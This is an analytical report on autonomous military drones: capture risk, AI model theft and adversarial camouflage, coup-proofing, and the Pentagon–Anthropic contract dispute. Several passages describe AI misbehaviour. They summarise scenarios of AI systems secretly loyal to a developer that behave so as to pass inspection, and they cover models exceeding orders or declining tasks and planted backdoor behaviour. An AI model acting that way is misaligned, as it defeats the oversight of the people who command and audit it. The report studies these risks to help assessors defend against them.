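Autonomy also replaces the machines' shared dependence on the link with a heavier shared dependence on their model, stored maps and computer module. An enemy who captures one machine may get to study all three. In the earlier breakdown, the link contributed half of the 1% shared risk. A force that no longer needs the link cuts its shared risk to 0.5% per mission, and its chance of a total failure in 30 missions falls from 26% to about 14%. But without a link, no operator can notice that the drones are attacking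 decoys and call them back. If this raises the model's share of the risk from 0.2% to 0.7%, the total returns to 1%.

A drone can also use a link when it has one and carry on with a simpler task when it does not. That seems a better design for most jobs, provided the fallback is really different. Ukraine's Ptashka-17 drone, which TechRadar describes, has a top speed of 140 km/h, just below the speed limit, but it flies entirely over satellite and would have stopped working when the limit fell to 60 or 80. Ukrainian forces used satellite communications from the Israeli company HiSKY for one attack in November, on a bridge between Russia and Crimea. HiSKY's service is separate but needs specialist operators, so it cannot easily replace Starshield for dozens of drones a day.

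An army can test how its force behaves without the link by switching the link off during an exercise, without warning the crews, and counting how many machines finish their missions. It should leave the link off for more than an hour, because batteries, stored orders and the crews' improvised fixes may last that long.

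## Estimating what capture gives the enemy

Most of the drones an army loses explode, burn or break up, but some land intact. Suppose an army loses 1,000 drones in a month and the enemy captures 0.5% of them intact. The enemy then gets five on average, and the chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only one lost drone in 1,000 is captured intact, the chance is still 63% in the first month and 95% within three months. To keep the monthly chance below 10%, the army would have to keep the share captured intact below one in 9,500.

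The formula treats the losses as independent. In practice intact drones may arrive in batches, for instance when a cold night drains many batteries at once, so some months will be better and others worse. Over a whole war this makes little difference. A planner should assume that the enemy has, or soon will have, a working example of any machine that the army uses in large numbers, and should estimate what the enemy can do with it. The enemy can gain four things:

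| What the enemy gains | What it takes | How long the advantage lasts | How the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | An intact find, spare parts and a way past any lock | Until it breaks or the parts run out | The machine turns up in enemy use |
| Knowledge of its design | Engineers and a workshop | Until the owner changes the design | Better-aimed jamming, or a copy years later |
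| Its AI model | A readable file, a laboratory that can get past the encryption, or a theft from the developer | Until the owner fields a model that fails differently | Decoys work surprisingly well, or nothing happens at all |
| Control of machines in service | Valid commands, or a flaw in the link or software | Until the owner changes the keys or closes the flaw | Machines ignore orders, unless the enemy only listens or waits |

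The number of captured machines matters mainly if the enemy wants to use them. Five extra drones would make little difference against a force that can lose 1,000 in a month. But if the enemy can read what is stored on one drone, it may learn the design and AI model of the whole fleet, and the other four would then add little.

### The American drone in Iran

On 4 December 2011 American operators lost control of an RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the CIA was flying near the Afghan-Iranian border. Four days later Iranian television showed the drone, which appeared almost undamaged. President Obama asked for it back and Iran refused, so nobody seriously disputes that Iran had it.

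Accounts differ on how the drone came down. Iran announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the drone and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control signals and then sent false GPS positions, so that the drone landed in Iran as if it were returning to its base in Afghanistan. American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by an inertial system, which measures the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. US officials said they had no indication of hostile fire. A malfunction would explain the loss of contact, but it would not so easily explain why an aircraft that fell from a great height looked almost whole. Some officials said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras.

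If the RQ-170 malfunctioned, Iran gained only one aircraft, but if Iran misled the drone's navigation, it also had a method that might work on other drones. The United States still flies the RQ-170 and used it over Venezuela in 2026, so the capture evidently did not make the type useless.

Iran claimed in April 2012 that it had extracted all of the data from the captured RQ-170. American officials doubted this because the drone had precautions for such a loss. In May 2014 Iran displayed a copy, which people familiar with the RQ-170's design called a mock-up that could not fly. Iran claimed that a copy had flown successfully that November. Better evidence of a flying copy came in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone of similar design and an Israeli general called it quite advanced. Iran therefore needed between three and just over six years to build a flying copy, and it remains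 unclear how much of the original's stealth and electronics the copy reproduces.

### What Ukraine finds in captured drones

Ukraine gets results from captured drones much faster, partly because it has many more of them. In June 2025 its military intelligence service published the main components of Russia's V2U drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module and only one GPS module. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the drone carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and that it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

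Ukraine could try to block a SIM card, but the V2Us it recovered later that year had no link to an operator, so knowing about the card may have been useful for only a few months. The processor reveals even less. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many companies use the same family of computers, including the Western drone makers Helsing and Skydio. The drone's capabilities depend on its software, and TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* found no independent confirmation of Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI-enabled weapon.

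The experimental Molniya drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in 2026 revealed more because their computers had no encryption. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, some of them failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two and photographed the modules, which Nvidia identified as its own. But the account of the code's contents comes only from Ukrainian officials and experts.

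Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This is a sensible response to a drone whose code lists the objects it attacks. But nobody has said that the captured code prompted it, and a strike on a petrol station could have been enough to suggest that the tanks were at risk. No published data show whether the sheeting works. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the same processor to four families of Russian weapons. A laboratory that has learned to read one of them has a head start on the others, even if each runs different software.

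### Why copying a model differs from seizing a tank

Crewed forces also lose equipment, sometimes in huge quantities. The Pentagon estimated that Afghan government forces held about $7 billion of American-funded equipment when the government fell in August 2021, and the Taliban took much of it. The Taliban could use captured trucks to move soldiers, but capturing them did not affect the trucks used by other armies.

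Losing one crewed machine can also expose a whole fleet. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where American and Japanese experts took it apart. The Soviet Union developed a new radar for the MiG-25 and was still refitting older aircraft in the early 1980s.

An AI model is more exposed than a radar or a tank because the enemy can copy it at almost no cost and test the copies without limit. An army that fires at a captured tank to find weak points in its armour soon damages the tank too badly to keep testing. A laboratory with a copy of a recognition model can show it a million pictures of camouflaged trucks, using a hundred computers at once, and keep the camouflage pattern that the model misses most often. That pattern should then usually fool every drone that runs the same version of the model, in similar light and from a similar angle.

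*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in civilian software, such as the models inside phone apps. In a preliminary test on a simple network, existing defences gave some protection against an attacker who had not seen the model's internals. Once the attacker had an identical model from another device, every defence failed except retraining the model with different settings. The researchers altered the test images digitally, so paint on a real truck would probably have a smaller effect.

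An army can replace an exposed model in weeks if it has a new one ready, whereas the Soviet Union needed years to refit its exposed MiG-25s.

### Control of machines still in service

The ability to command machines still in service is the most dangerous of the four gains, and probably the rarest. A captured machine helps the enemy do this only if it contains something the other machines will accept, such as a shared command key. If every drone has its own key, the key from a captured drone works only on that drone.

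Weaker forms of access are better documented. In 2009 American officials disclosed that Iraqi militants had used software costing about $26 to record unencrypted video from Predator drones. The militants could not steer the drones, but the Americans had no sign of the interception until troops found the recordings on the militants' laptops.

Good design can make control much harder to seize. In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave a team of professional hackers access to part of the computer system on Little Bird, an uncrewed helicopter. The hackers could not reach the flight controls in six weeks because the helicopter ran software that was mathematically proven to keep the parts of the system separate. The test involved only one aircraft and one team, and the software would not stop an insider with a valid key.

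### How well developers and armies protect their models

A state may not need a wreck if it can copy the model from the developer. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for AI models. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 against organised criminals or an insider, and level 5 against a leading state that treats the theft as a priority. The researchers also identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

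In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, a leader of a task force working towards level 5, estimated that most of the leading AI companies were at about level 2 or 3. This was a personal estimate from someone who campaigns for better security, and some companies may have improved since. The companies' own commitments also leave a gap. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic, which develops *Claude*, says its current standard covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques but not novel attack chains, and expects to need a higher one.

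Level 5 is still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is intended to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, against an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and an owner who does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

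Very little public evidence shows how well armies protect the recognition software inside their drones. The unencrypted Russian modules are a bad sign, but they came from an experimental programme. The Dakota Digital Academy essay quotes a US Air Force Research Laboratory official who said that programme offices and contractors lacked good visibility into the electronics they were delivering. Some armies may protect their software much better than this evidence suggests, because they would keep effective protection secret.

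### Carrying the model or leaving it at home

A drone that carries its own model can keep fighting when jamming cuts its link, but the enemy may get the model whenever such a drone comes down intact. A drone can instead send its pictures to a distant computer that runs the model and returns instructions. Its wreck then contains little worth studying, but the drone is nearly useless without the link, which often runs through satellites that many other machines also need.

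A simple comparison shows which design gets more hits. Let *j* be the share of sorties on which jamming cuts the link, and *e* the share of its hits that the onboard model loses because the enemy has studied it. Suppose both designs otherwise hit with the same probability *h*:

- the drone that relies on a distant computer hits on *h* × (1 − *j*) of its sorties
- the drone that carries its model hits on *h* × (1 − *e*) of its sorties

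Carrying the model is therefore better as long as *e* is smaller than *j*. With invented values of 40% for *h*, 60% for *j* and 30% for *e*, 1,000 sorties produce 160 hits with the distant computer and 280 with the onboard model.

Jamming is so common near the front in Ukraine that it makes sense to put target recognition software on the drone even if the enemy will eventually read it. For software that plans operations or analyses satellite images far from the front, *j* may be close to zero, so there is little reason to load it onto anything that might be lost.

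These are averages, however. Jamming usually affects one area, but a camouflage pattern that fools the model may work against every copy on the same day. The formula also leaves out the possibility that someone steals the distant model or destroys the computer that runs it. An enemy who captures a drone with a valid login might send pictures to the distant model and record its answers until the owner blocks that drone.

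### Erasure, encryption, smaller models and replacement

An army can program a drone to erase its model when it crashes, loses contact for too long or detects that someone is opening it. Suppose erasure works on 90% of the drones that the enemy would otherwise get intact. If the army loses 1,000 drones a month, the enemy then gets a readable model from an average of 0.5 of them instead of five. Its chance of getting at least one is still 39% in the first month and 95% within six months. If erasure works 99% of the time, the chance is about 5% in a month and 45% in a year.

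Erasure fails when the crash cuts the power before the computer can finish, and drones can also erase their models by mistake. If 1% do so on each mission, a force that flies 1,000 drones loses the use of ten per mission in order to keep the enemy from reading about five a month. If loss of contact triggers the erasure, an enemy with a powerful jammer might disable a large part of the force at once. The owner can also try to destroy the wreck. Dick Cheney, the former vice-president, said that Obama should have ordered an airstrike on the captured RQ-170. That would have risked a war, and an airstrike can't destroy a small drone that nobody can find.

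Encryption makes a stored model unreadable without a key. It would have made the Zaporizhzhia modules much harder to read, and it costs little. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so the key must be on board during the flight or arrive over a link. Some processors decrypt and run the model in a protected area. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that such protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable opponents, and propose a tamper-resistant hardware module instead. Several of them disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar point about commercial AI chips, whose makers do not design them to resist physical attacks, the main threat to a captured drone.

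A state may still struggle to read a chip it holds. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to study whether an attacker could work out a model from a chip's power consumption. Recovering the exact weights of a complete, realistic model remains an open challenge. An approximate copy was much easier to get and could still help an attacker design deceptive images, but even this approach failed when the simulation included realistic noise. An enemy may not need a copy, though. If the captured drone still runs, engineers can show it decoys and watch how it reacts without decrypting the model.

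The army can also put a smaller model on the drone and keep the larger one at home. A drone that hunts only fuel trucks does not need software that recognises 50 other targets, and without that software a captured drone reveals less about the rest of the force. But the small model may make more mistakes, and the enemy can still use it to learn how to hide fuel trucks. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) cites research suggesting that compressed models, which developers shrink to fit small devices, may also be easier to steal.

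An army that relies on rapid replacement accepts that the enemy will get the model and tries to make it worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy captures each new model on its first day and needs three weeks to field a decoy that halves the drones' hits. If the army replaces the model every eight weeks, the decoy works for five of them, and *e* is 5/8 × 50%, or about 31%. If the army replaces it every four weeks, the decoy works for only one week, and *e* falls to 12.5%.

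Some of this work is necessary anyway. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. But full retraining is expensive, and an update that adds only a few new pictures may leave the old weakness in place. The army should therefore test the new model against the old decoys before relying on the update.

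Zhang and colleagues propose a method that uses fewer resources, giving each device a slightly different version of the same model. In their own tests, it reduced the success of attacks copied from one device to another by about 49% on average and 81% at best. That would help, but on average much of the problem would remain, and an army would have to check that no version had become worse at recognising real targets.

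Encryption and replacement work best together, because the encryption only has to last until the model is replaced. If the enemy needs five weeks to get past the encryption and three more to field a decoy, an army that replaces the model every eight weeks retires it just as the decoy is ready. The army can estimate how long the encryption will last by giving one of its own drones to outside engineers and timing them. The enemy will probably get faster with practice, so the army should repeat the test whenever it changes the drone.

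## Judging who inside the state could turn the force

An enemy must steal a valid key or find a flaw in the software to command another state's machines, but some people inside the state already have the keys. A president, a general or a supplier's chief executive might use them to turn the force against the government or the public, and the encryption that protects a captured drone would not stop them.

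Human armies have always posed the same danger, and decades of research by political scientists suggest what would change if machines did the fighting.

### Why rulers fear good armies

Armed forces strong enough to protect a state are also strong enough to threaten it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler who weakens the army to protect himself from it becomes easier for rebels or foreign enemies to defeat. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that the danger of a coup is smaller than it looks when the state has a powerful enemy. Officers who overthrow the government also take over its war, so they gain less from a coup when the enemy is stronger.

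Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that officers have a second way to be disloyal. They can stay in their barracks when a crowd or a rebel army comes for the ruler. His argument runs as follows:

1. A dictator needs soldiers to defeat uprisings and rebellions, and competent soldiers do this better.
2. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact.
3. Its officers therefore lose little if the dictator falls, and have little reason to fight for him even if they have no wish to rule.
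4. A dictator who foresees this gains less from a competent army than its skill suggests, so he usually puts loyalty first.
5. The exception is a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite. Competent officers will fight such a movement because they would fall with the dictator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator's professional army defeats an uprising 90% of the time if it fights, but has only a 50% chance of fighting. The dictator then survives 45% of the time. A less skilled guard made up of his relatives wins only 60% of the time if it fights, but has a 95% chance of fighting, so he survives 57% of the time. If the rebels are radicals who would shoot the generals, the professional army might also have a 95% chance of fighting, which would raise his chance of surviving with it to about 86%.

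In February 2011, Egypt's army behaved roughly as Paine would expect. It did not clear the protesters out of central Cairo, President Hosni Mubarak fell after 18 days of protests, and the generals kept their positions. Iran in 1979 is a harder case, because officers act on how they expect a new regime to treat them, and they can be wrong. The Iranian generals declared the army neutral in the last days of the revolution, and the new government executed many of them.

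For judging who would defend a government against its own people, Paine's focus on what would happen to the officers if the ruler lost is more useful than McMahon and Slantchev's focus on how strong the enemy is.

### Dividing the army, and what it costs

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad then took power and held it until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq from 1979 until the American invasion of 2003.

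Quinlivan finds that the regimes in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia used the same methods to guard against coups. Each regime gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to it by family, ethnicity or religion. It built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and several security agencies that watched the army and one another. It also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded all of these measures.

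The number of people a ruler can trust limits the size of the force he can staff with them. The Alawites, Assad's religious community, made up about 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but a state that has to keep order by force may need as many as 20. Large armies are even harder to fill from one trusted community. To provide 10,000 men of that age, roughly the lower ranks of a division, a community needs more than 70,000 members even if every eligible man serves. Saddam's tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or some 22,000 people, so it could have supplied only about 3,000, and he had to arm people he did not fully trust.

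These precautions reduce fighting power. Quinlivan argues that Iraq and Syria could not use their full military potential as long as their leaders diverted resources to protect themselves. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge blames practices such as promoting officers for loyalty, restricting training and keeping decisions at the top. Iraq fought poorly against Iran for years under these practices. After a serious defeat in 1986, Saddam relaxed them for part of the army, and those units fought much better in 1988. Since they came from the same country and had much the same equipment, it is hard to blame the earlier failures on Iraqi society or Soviet weapons.

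It is less clear how much safety rulers gain in return. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), which uses data from many countries and 16 case studies, finds that counterbalancing, or setting other security forces against the army, makes coups less likely to succeed. This is mainly because it gives some soldiers an incentive to resist; it does less to stop the different forces from coordinating. In an interview published by Hamilton College, De Bruin adds that counterbalancing does not deter attempts, can provoke them by causing resentment, and raises the risk of a failed coup turning into a civil war. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer and rulers lasted longer, but the risk of falling to a coup at some point in those longer reigns remained high.

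### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service. They formally commanded almost every armed person in the country, and they sent thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

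Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside its parliament building and called on people to resist. That evening Major Sergei Yevdokimov, an officer in one of the divisions sent to take control of the city, switched a few of his tanks to the parliament's side. They could not have defeated the hundreds of other tanks, but every officer in Moscow could now see that one unit had changed sides without being punished.

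The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. They needed Alpha, the KGB's special assault unit, but its officers did not want to attack through a crowd of civilians. Several army commanders also stalled. The assault never happened, though accounts differ on whether Alpha's officers refused outright or delayed until nobody dared to give the final order. Three civilians had died by the time the defence minister ordered the troops out the next day, and the coup collapsed.

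Very few soldiers openly disobeyed, so the refusals did not change the balance of firepower. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in several Ghanaian coups, offers an explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014). He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do, rather than the contest of strength or popularity that people often imagine. Most officers badly want to avoid fighting their own army and want to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do.

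Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer assigns a value of 10 to backing a government that survives, 6 to joining a coup that succeeds, and 0 to being on the losing side. If *p* is the probability he assigns to the coup succeeding, he does better to join when 6*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 62.5%. An officer who prefers the government will therefore help to overthrow it if he is confident enough that others will.

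Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, which is why they so often go first to the radio or television station. Generals succeed more often than sergeants because they can influence what many units expect by issuing orders. The Soviet plotters had the advantage of rank but used it badly. They left Yeltsin free, gave a nervous press conference in which the acting president's hands shook, and let the state television news show Yeltsin on a tank. Yevdokimov's few tanks and Alpha's reluctance then made others more likely to expect the coup to fail.

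Singh's account is convincing for Moscow, but expectations are easier to identify after a coup attempt than to measure before one. An analyst in July 1991 could have listed the units near the capital, but would have struggled to say what each commander expected the others to do.

### If the soldiers cannot refuse

All of this research assumes that soldiers can refuse, desert or wait to see who wins. A machine that only carries out valid orders cannot do any of these. It has no career to protect under the next government, so Paine's second form of disloyalty disappears, and other units' expectations don't affect what it does.

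Machines also raise Quinlivan's limit on the size of force that a trusted community can staff. If one trusted person could supervise 20 ground robots (an invented figure), a force of 10,000 robots would need 500 supervisors. A community of about 3,600 people, one-sixth the size of Saddam's tribe, could supply them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that this is dangerous. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper argues that even dictators have needed help from many people, who could refuse. AI that can replace those people removes this check, and it may do so in any of three ways.

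One risk is that the machines are openly built to be loyal to one leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he can justify demanding that the machines obey him. Designers might train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first, especially if the army is hurrying to prepare for an imminent war. The machines could then carry out an illegal order because nobody had specified that the law takes priority.

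The second is hidden loyalty, in which somebody builds AI that appears to serve the state but secretly serves its builder. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. In its scenario, a chief executive first replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems, so no employee is left to object. He has those systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next until one designs weapons. By the time the army inspects the weapons, the tampering is several generations old and the AI behaves so as to pass inspection. Researchers have already planted hidden behaviour in experimental models, but Forethought considers such deception basic and easy to discover at present.

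The third is exclusive access. A few people might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. That could happen because only one company or government project can afford the best AI, or because its leaders restrict access to themselves.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time. The first two also need AI to be at work in key institutions such as the army. The requirements differ between the routes to a coup:

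| Route | Does it need more capable AI? | Does it need more widely armed machines? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders openly loyal machines to act | Yes, to replace soldiers, but not merely to obey | Yes |
| A developer uses machines with a hidden loyalty | Yes, to plant it unnoticed and pass inspections | Yes |
| A small group hacks many machines at once | Yes, with a large lead over the defenders | Yes |
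| A small group secretly builds its own force | Yes, enough to design and manufacture weapons almost without people | No |
| Plotters use AI to support an ordinary coup | Yes for a decisive advantage, less for deception | No |

AI has improved quickly since 2025, so an assessor should recheck the middle column more often than the last one. Armies buy and deploy machines more slowly than companies release new models.

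The first row is closer to present technology than the table may suggest. A machine doesn't need intelligence to obey, and Forethought notes that armies design today's military AI only to follow instructions, leaving the operators responsible for legality. But machines still can't do everything that soldiers do in a coup. An attack drone can kill a minister, but it can't arrest him, search a building or run a checkpoint. Ukraine's ground robots have held trenches for weeks, but that doesn't show they could control a capital full of civilians.

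However, the machines may not have to carry out the whole coup themselves. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. According to Singh, the rest of the army often stands aside because it expects the plotters to win. A few hundred machines that are certain to follow the plotters' orders could create that expectation. If Alpha had been a unit of robots, the assault would have gone ahead, and any officer who knew it was coming would have had less reason to hold out.

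The case in the last row needs no armed machines. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Plotters could seize a radio station for the same purpose, but a general might doubt a broadcast and believe the AI system he uses every day. A cautious officer could still telephone a colleague to check, so the trick would work best if the plotters also controlled the telephones.

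Forethought calls the overall risk "alarmingly high", but its evidence for that is weaker than its account of how such a coup might work. Its scenarios are plausible, but each needs several things to go wrong in turn, and an assessor cannot derive a probability from them. The scenario with openly loyal machines is the most persuasive because it requires no secret plot, only a legal but careless decision about whom the machines obey.

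### The case for machines that obey

Mutiny can harm the public. In 1917 soldiers in about half of France's divisions refused to attack, while Germany occupied part of their country. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that some 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. A state defending itself against an invasion would be safer with a force that does not desert. But the French mutinies also had some value, because they showed the high command that its offensives were hopeless, and the new commander, Philippe Pétain, stopped the worst of them. An army of obedient machines would have given no such warning and would have kept attacking until all of them were destroyed.

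Machines that don't respond to rumours can also protect a lawful government. Plotters who depend on a bluff need officers to give in, but machines that act only on commands will not change sides because of a television report that the president has fled. This helps whichever side controls the commands when the crisis begins.

Human soldiers are also a less reliable check than the Moscow case suggests. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership removed him and sent his troops in under other officers, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Its commander had offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once.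 Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped.

These cases weaken the claim that people will refuse a monstrous order, but a small chance of refusal can still matter if there are many units. If each of ten units independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten machine units run the same model, and it has a 10% chance of rejecting the order, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal stays near 10%. Human refusals are not fully independent either, because soldiers watch each other. In Moscow the first refusals encouraged more, but in Beijing Xu's superiors replaced him before his example could spread.

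A more practical objection is that today's machines need many people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Small drones need far fewer, but people still have to charge, repair, load and launch them, and suppliers have to keep sending parts. Any of these people could refuse, which suggests that a lone dictator with a drone army is a long way off.

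The objection is right about a long war, but a coup can be over in days, and the one in Moscow lasted less than three. A supplier who stops delivering parts affects the force weeks later, and a technician who walks out may already have charged the batteries. The people who matter most are those whose refusal would stop the machines within hours. For most drones today, they still include the pilots, so the check remains. It weakens with every improvement that lets one operator control more machines or lets machines wait fully loaded until an order arrives.

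An army and an interior ministry could also each have their own machines and check each other, as rival forces do in many countries now. De Bruin's findings suggest that such counterbalancing works mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. Machines have no such reasons, so two machine forces would balance each other only if different people commanded them and those people had something to lose. Two forces that accept the same master key are effectively one force. Separating them fully may worsen the risk of civil war that De Bruin describes, because human soldiers often hesitate to fire on their countrymen and the machines would not.

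### What an assessor can find in documents

An assessor can find out how many people a plotter would have to persuade, even though nobody can know a future plotter's intentions. The information is in command regulations, supply contracts, budgets, and lists of who may sign software updates. Four questions cover most of what matters.

**How many people must agree before the machines act?** The assessor should look for the smallest group that could set the force in motion by any route, which may be much smaller than the official chain of command. Consider a hypothetical force of 1,000 drones. Officially, an order passes from the president through the chief of staff and four brigade commanders to 40 operators, who each release 25 drones. That chain has 46 people. If a quarter of the force is enough for a coup, the president needs only the chief of staff, one brigade commander and ten operators,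 which makes 13 people including himself. If three officials can together approve a software update that could make the drones take orders directly from his office, he needs only those three, which makes four people.

It also matters whether the leader can replace a person who refuses an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order the same evening. The refusals caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon, but the prosecutor still lost his job. An official whom the president can replace within hours should therefore count as a weaker check than one whom only parliament or a court can remove.

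Some documents that seem relevant do not show who inside the state could turn the force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as revised in 2023, requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They approve a type of weapon, and the directive does not require them to agree each time somebody uses it.

**Who controls the signing keys and software updates?** A contract may let the supplier change software on machines the army owns. The assessor should ask for the names of those who signed the last ten updates and check whether one person could have authorised an update alone. If the rules require two signatures but the same office manages both signing accounts, the second signature adds little protection.

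**Who can countermand an order?** Someone has to be able to stop the machines after they have started, and that person should not depend on whoever gave the order. A switch in the president's office protects the state against a rebellious general but not against the president. The assessor should also ask whether anyone has used the switch in an exercise and how many machines stopped, because a drone flying without a communications link will not receive the signal.

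**Does any armed body lie outside the system?** This might be a crewed brigade, a police force or a regional guard. It counts only if it can move, communicate and shoot without the network that controls the machines, and if the leader who commands the machines cannot also take command of it. The US National Guard, for example, normally answers to state governors, but the president can call it into federal service. The assessor should also check where the body keeps its ammunition and where it is based, because a loyal brigade two days' drive from the capital may arrive after everyone else has accepted one side as the winner.

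## Judging whether suppliers and AI models will comply

A lawful order can fail even if everyone in the chain of command is loyal, because in an AI-enabled force it passes through software that a company built. The company may stop supplying the software, or the software may do something its users did not order. An assessor should separate four cases, because each has a different cause and leaves different evidence:

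| What goes wrong | Who decided it | What it affects | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws its service | The supplier, or a government with power over it | At once, whatever runs on the supplier's equipment; later, whatever needs its updates | Contracts, and where the software runs |
| The model declines a task | The supplier, through training, perhaps without foreseeing this task | Every copy that receives a similar task | Trials with the army's own tasks |
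| The model exceeds its orders | Nobody | Any copy with similar goals and tools | Trials with forbidden targets in reach |
| The model carries planted behaviour | Whoever tampered with it | Every copy that meets the trigger | Training records and audits |

A supplier can withdraw a service, as SpaceX did when it disconnected Russia's smuggled terminals. An AI model may be right to refuse an order, just as the law requires soldiers to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. But a commander needs to know beforehand which orders a model will refuse.

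Much of the public evidence about withdrawal and refusal comes from a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

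At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.

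Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

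Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In early March Hegseth formalized the designation under two statutes.

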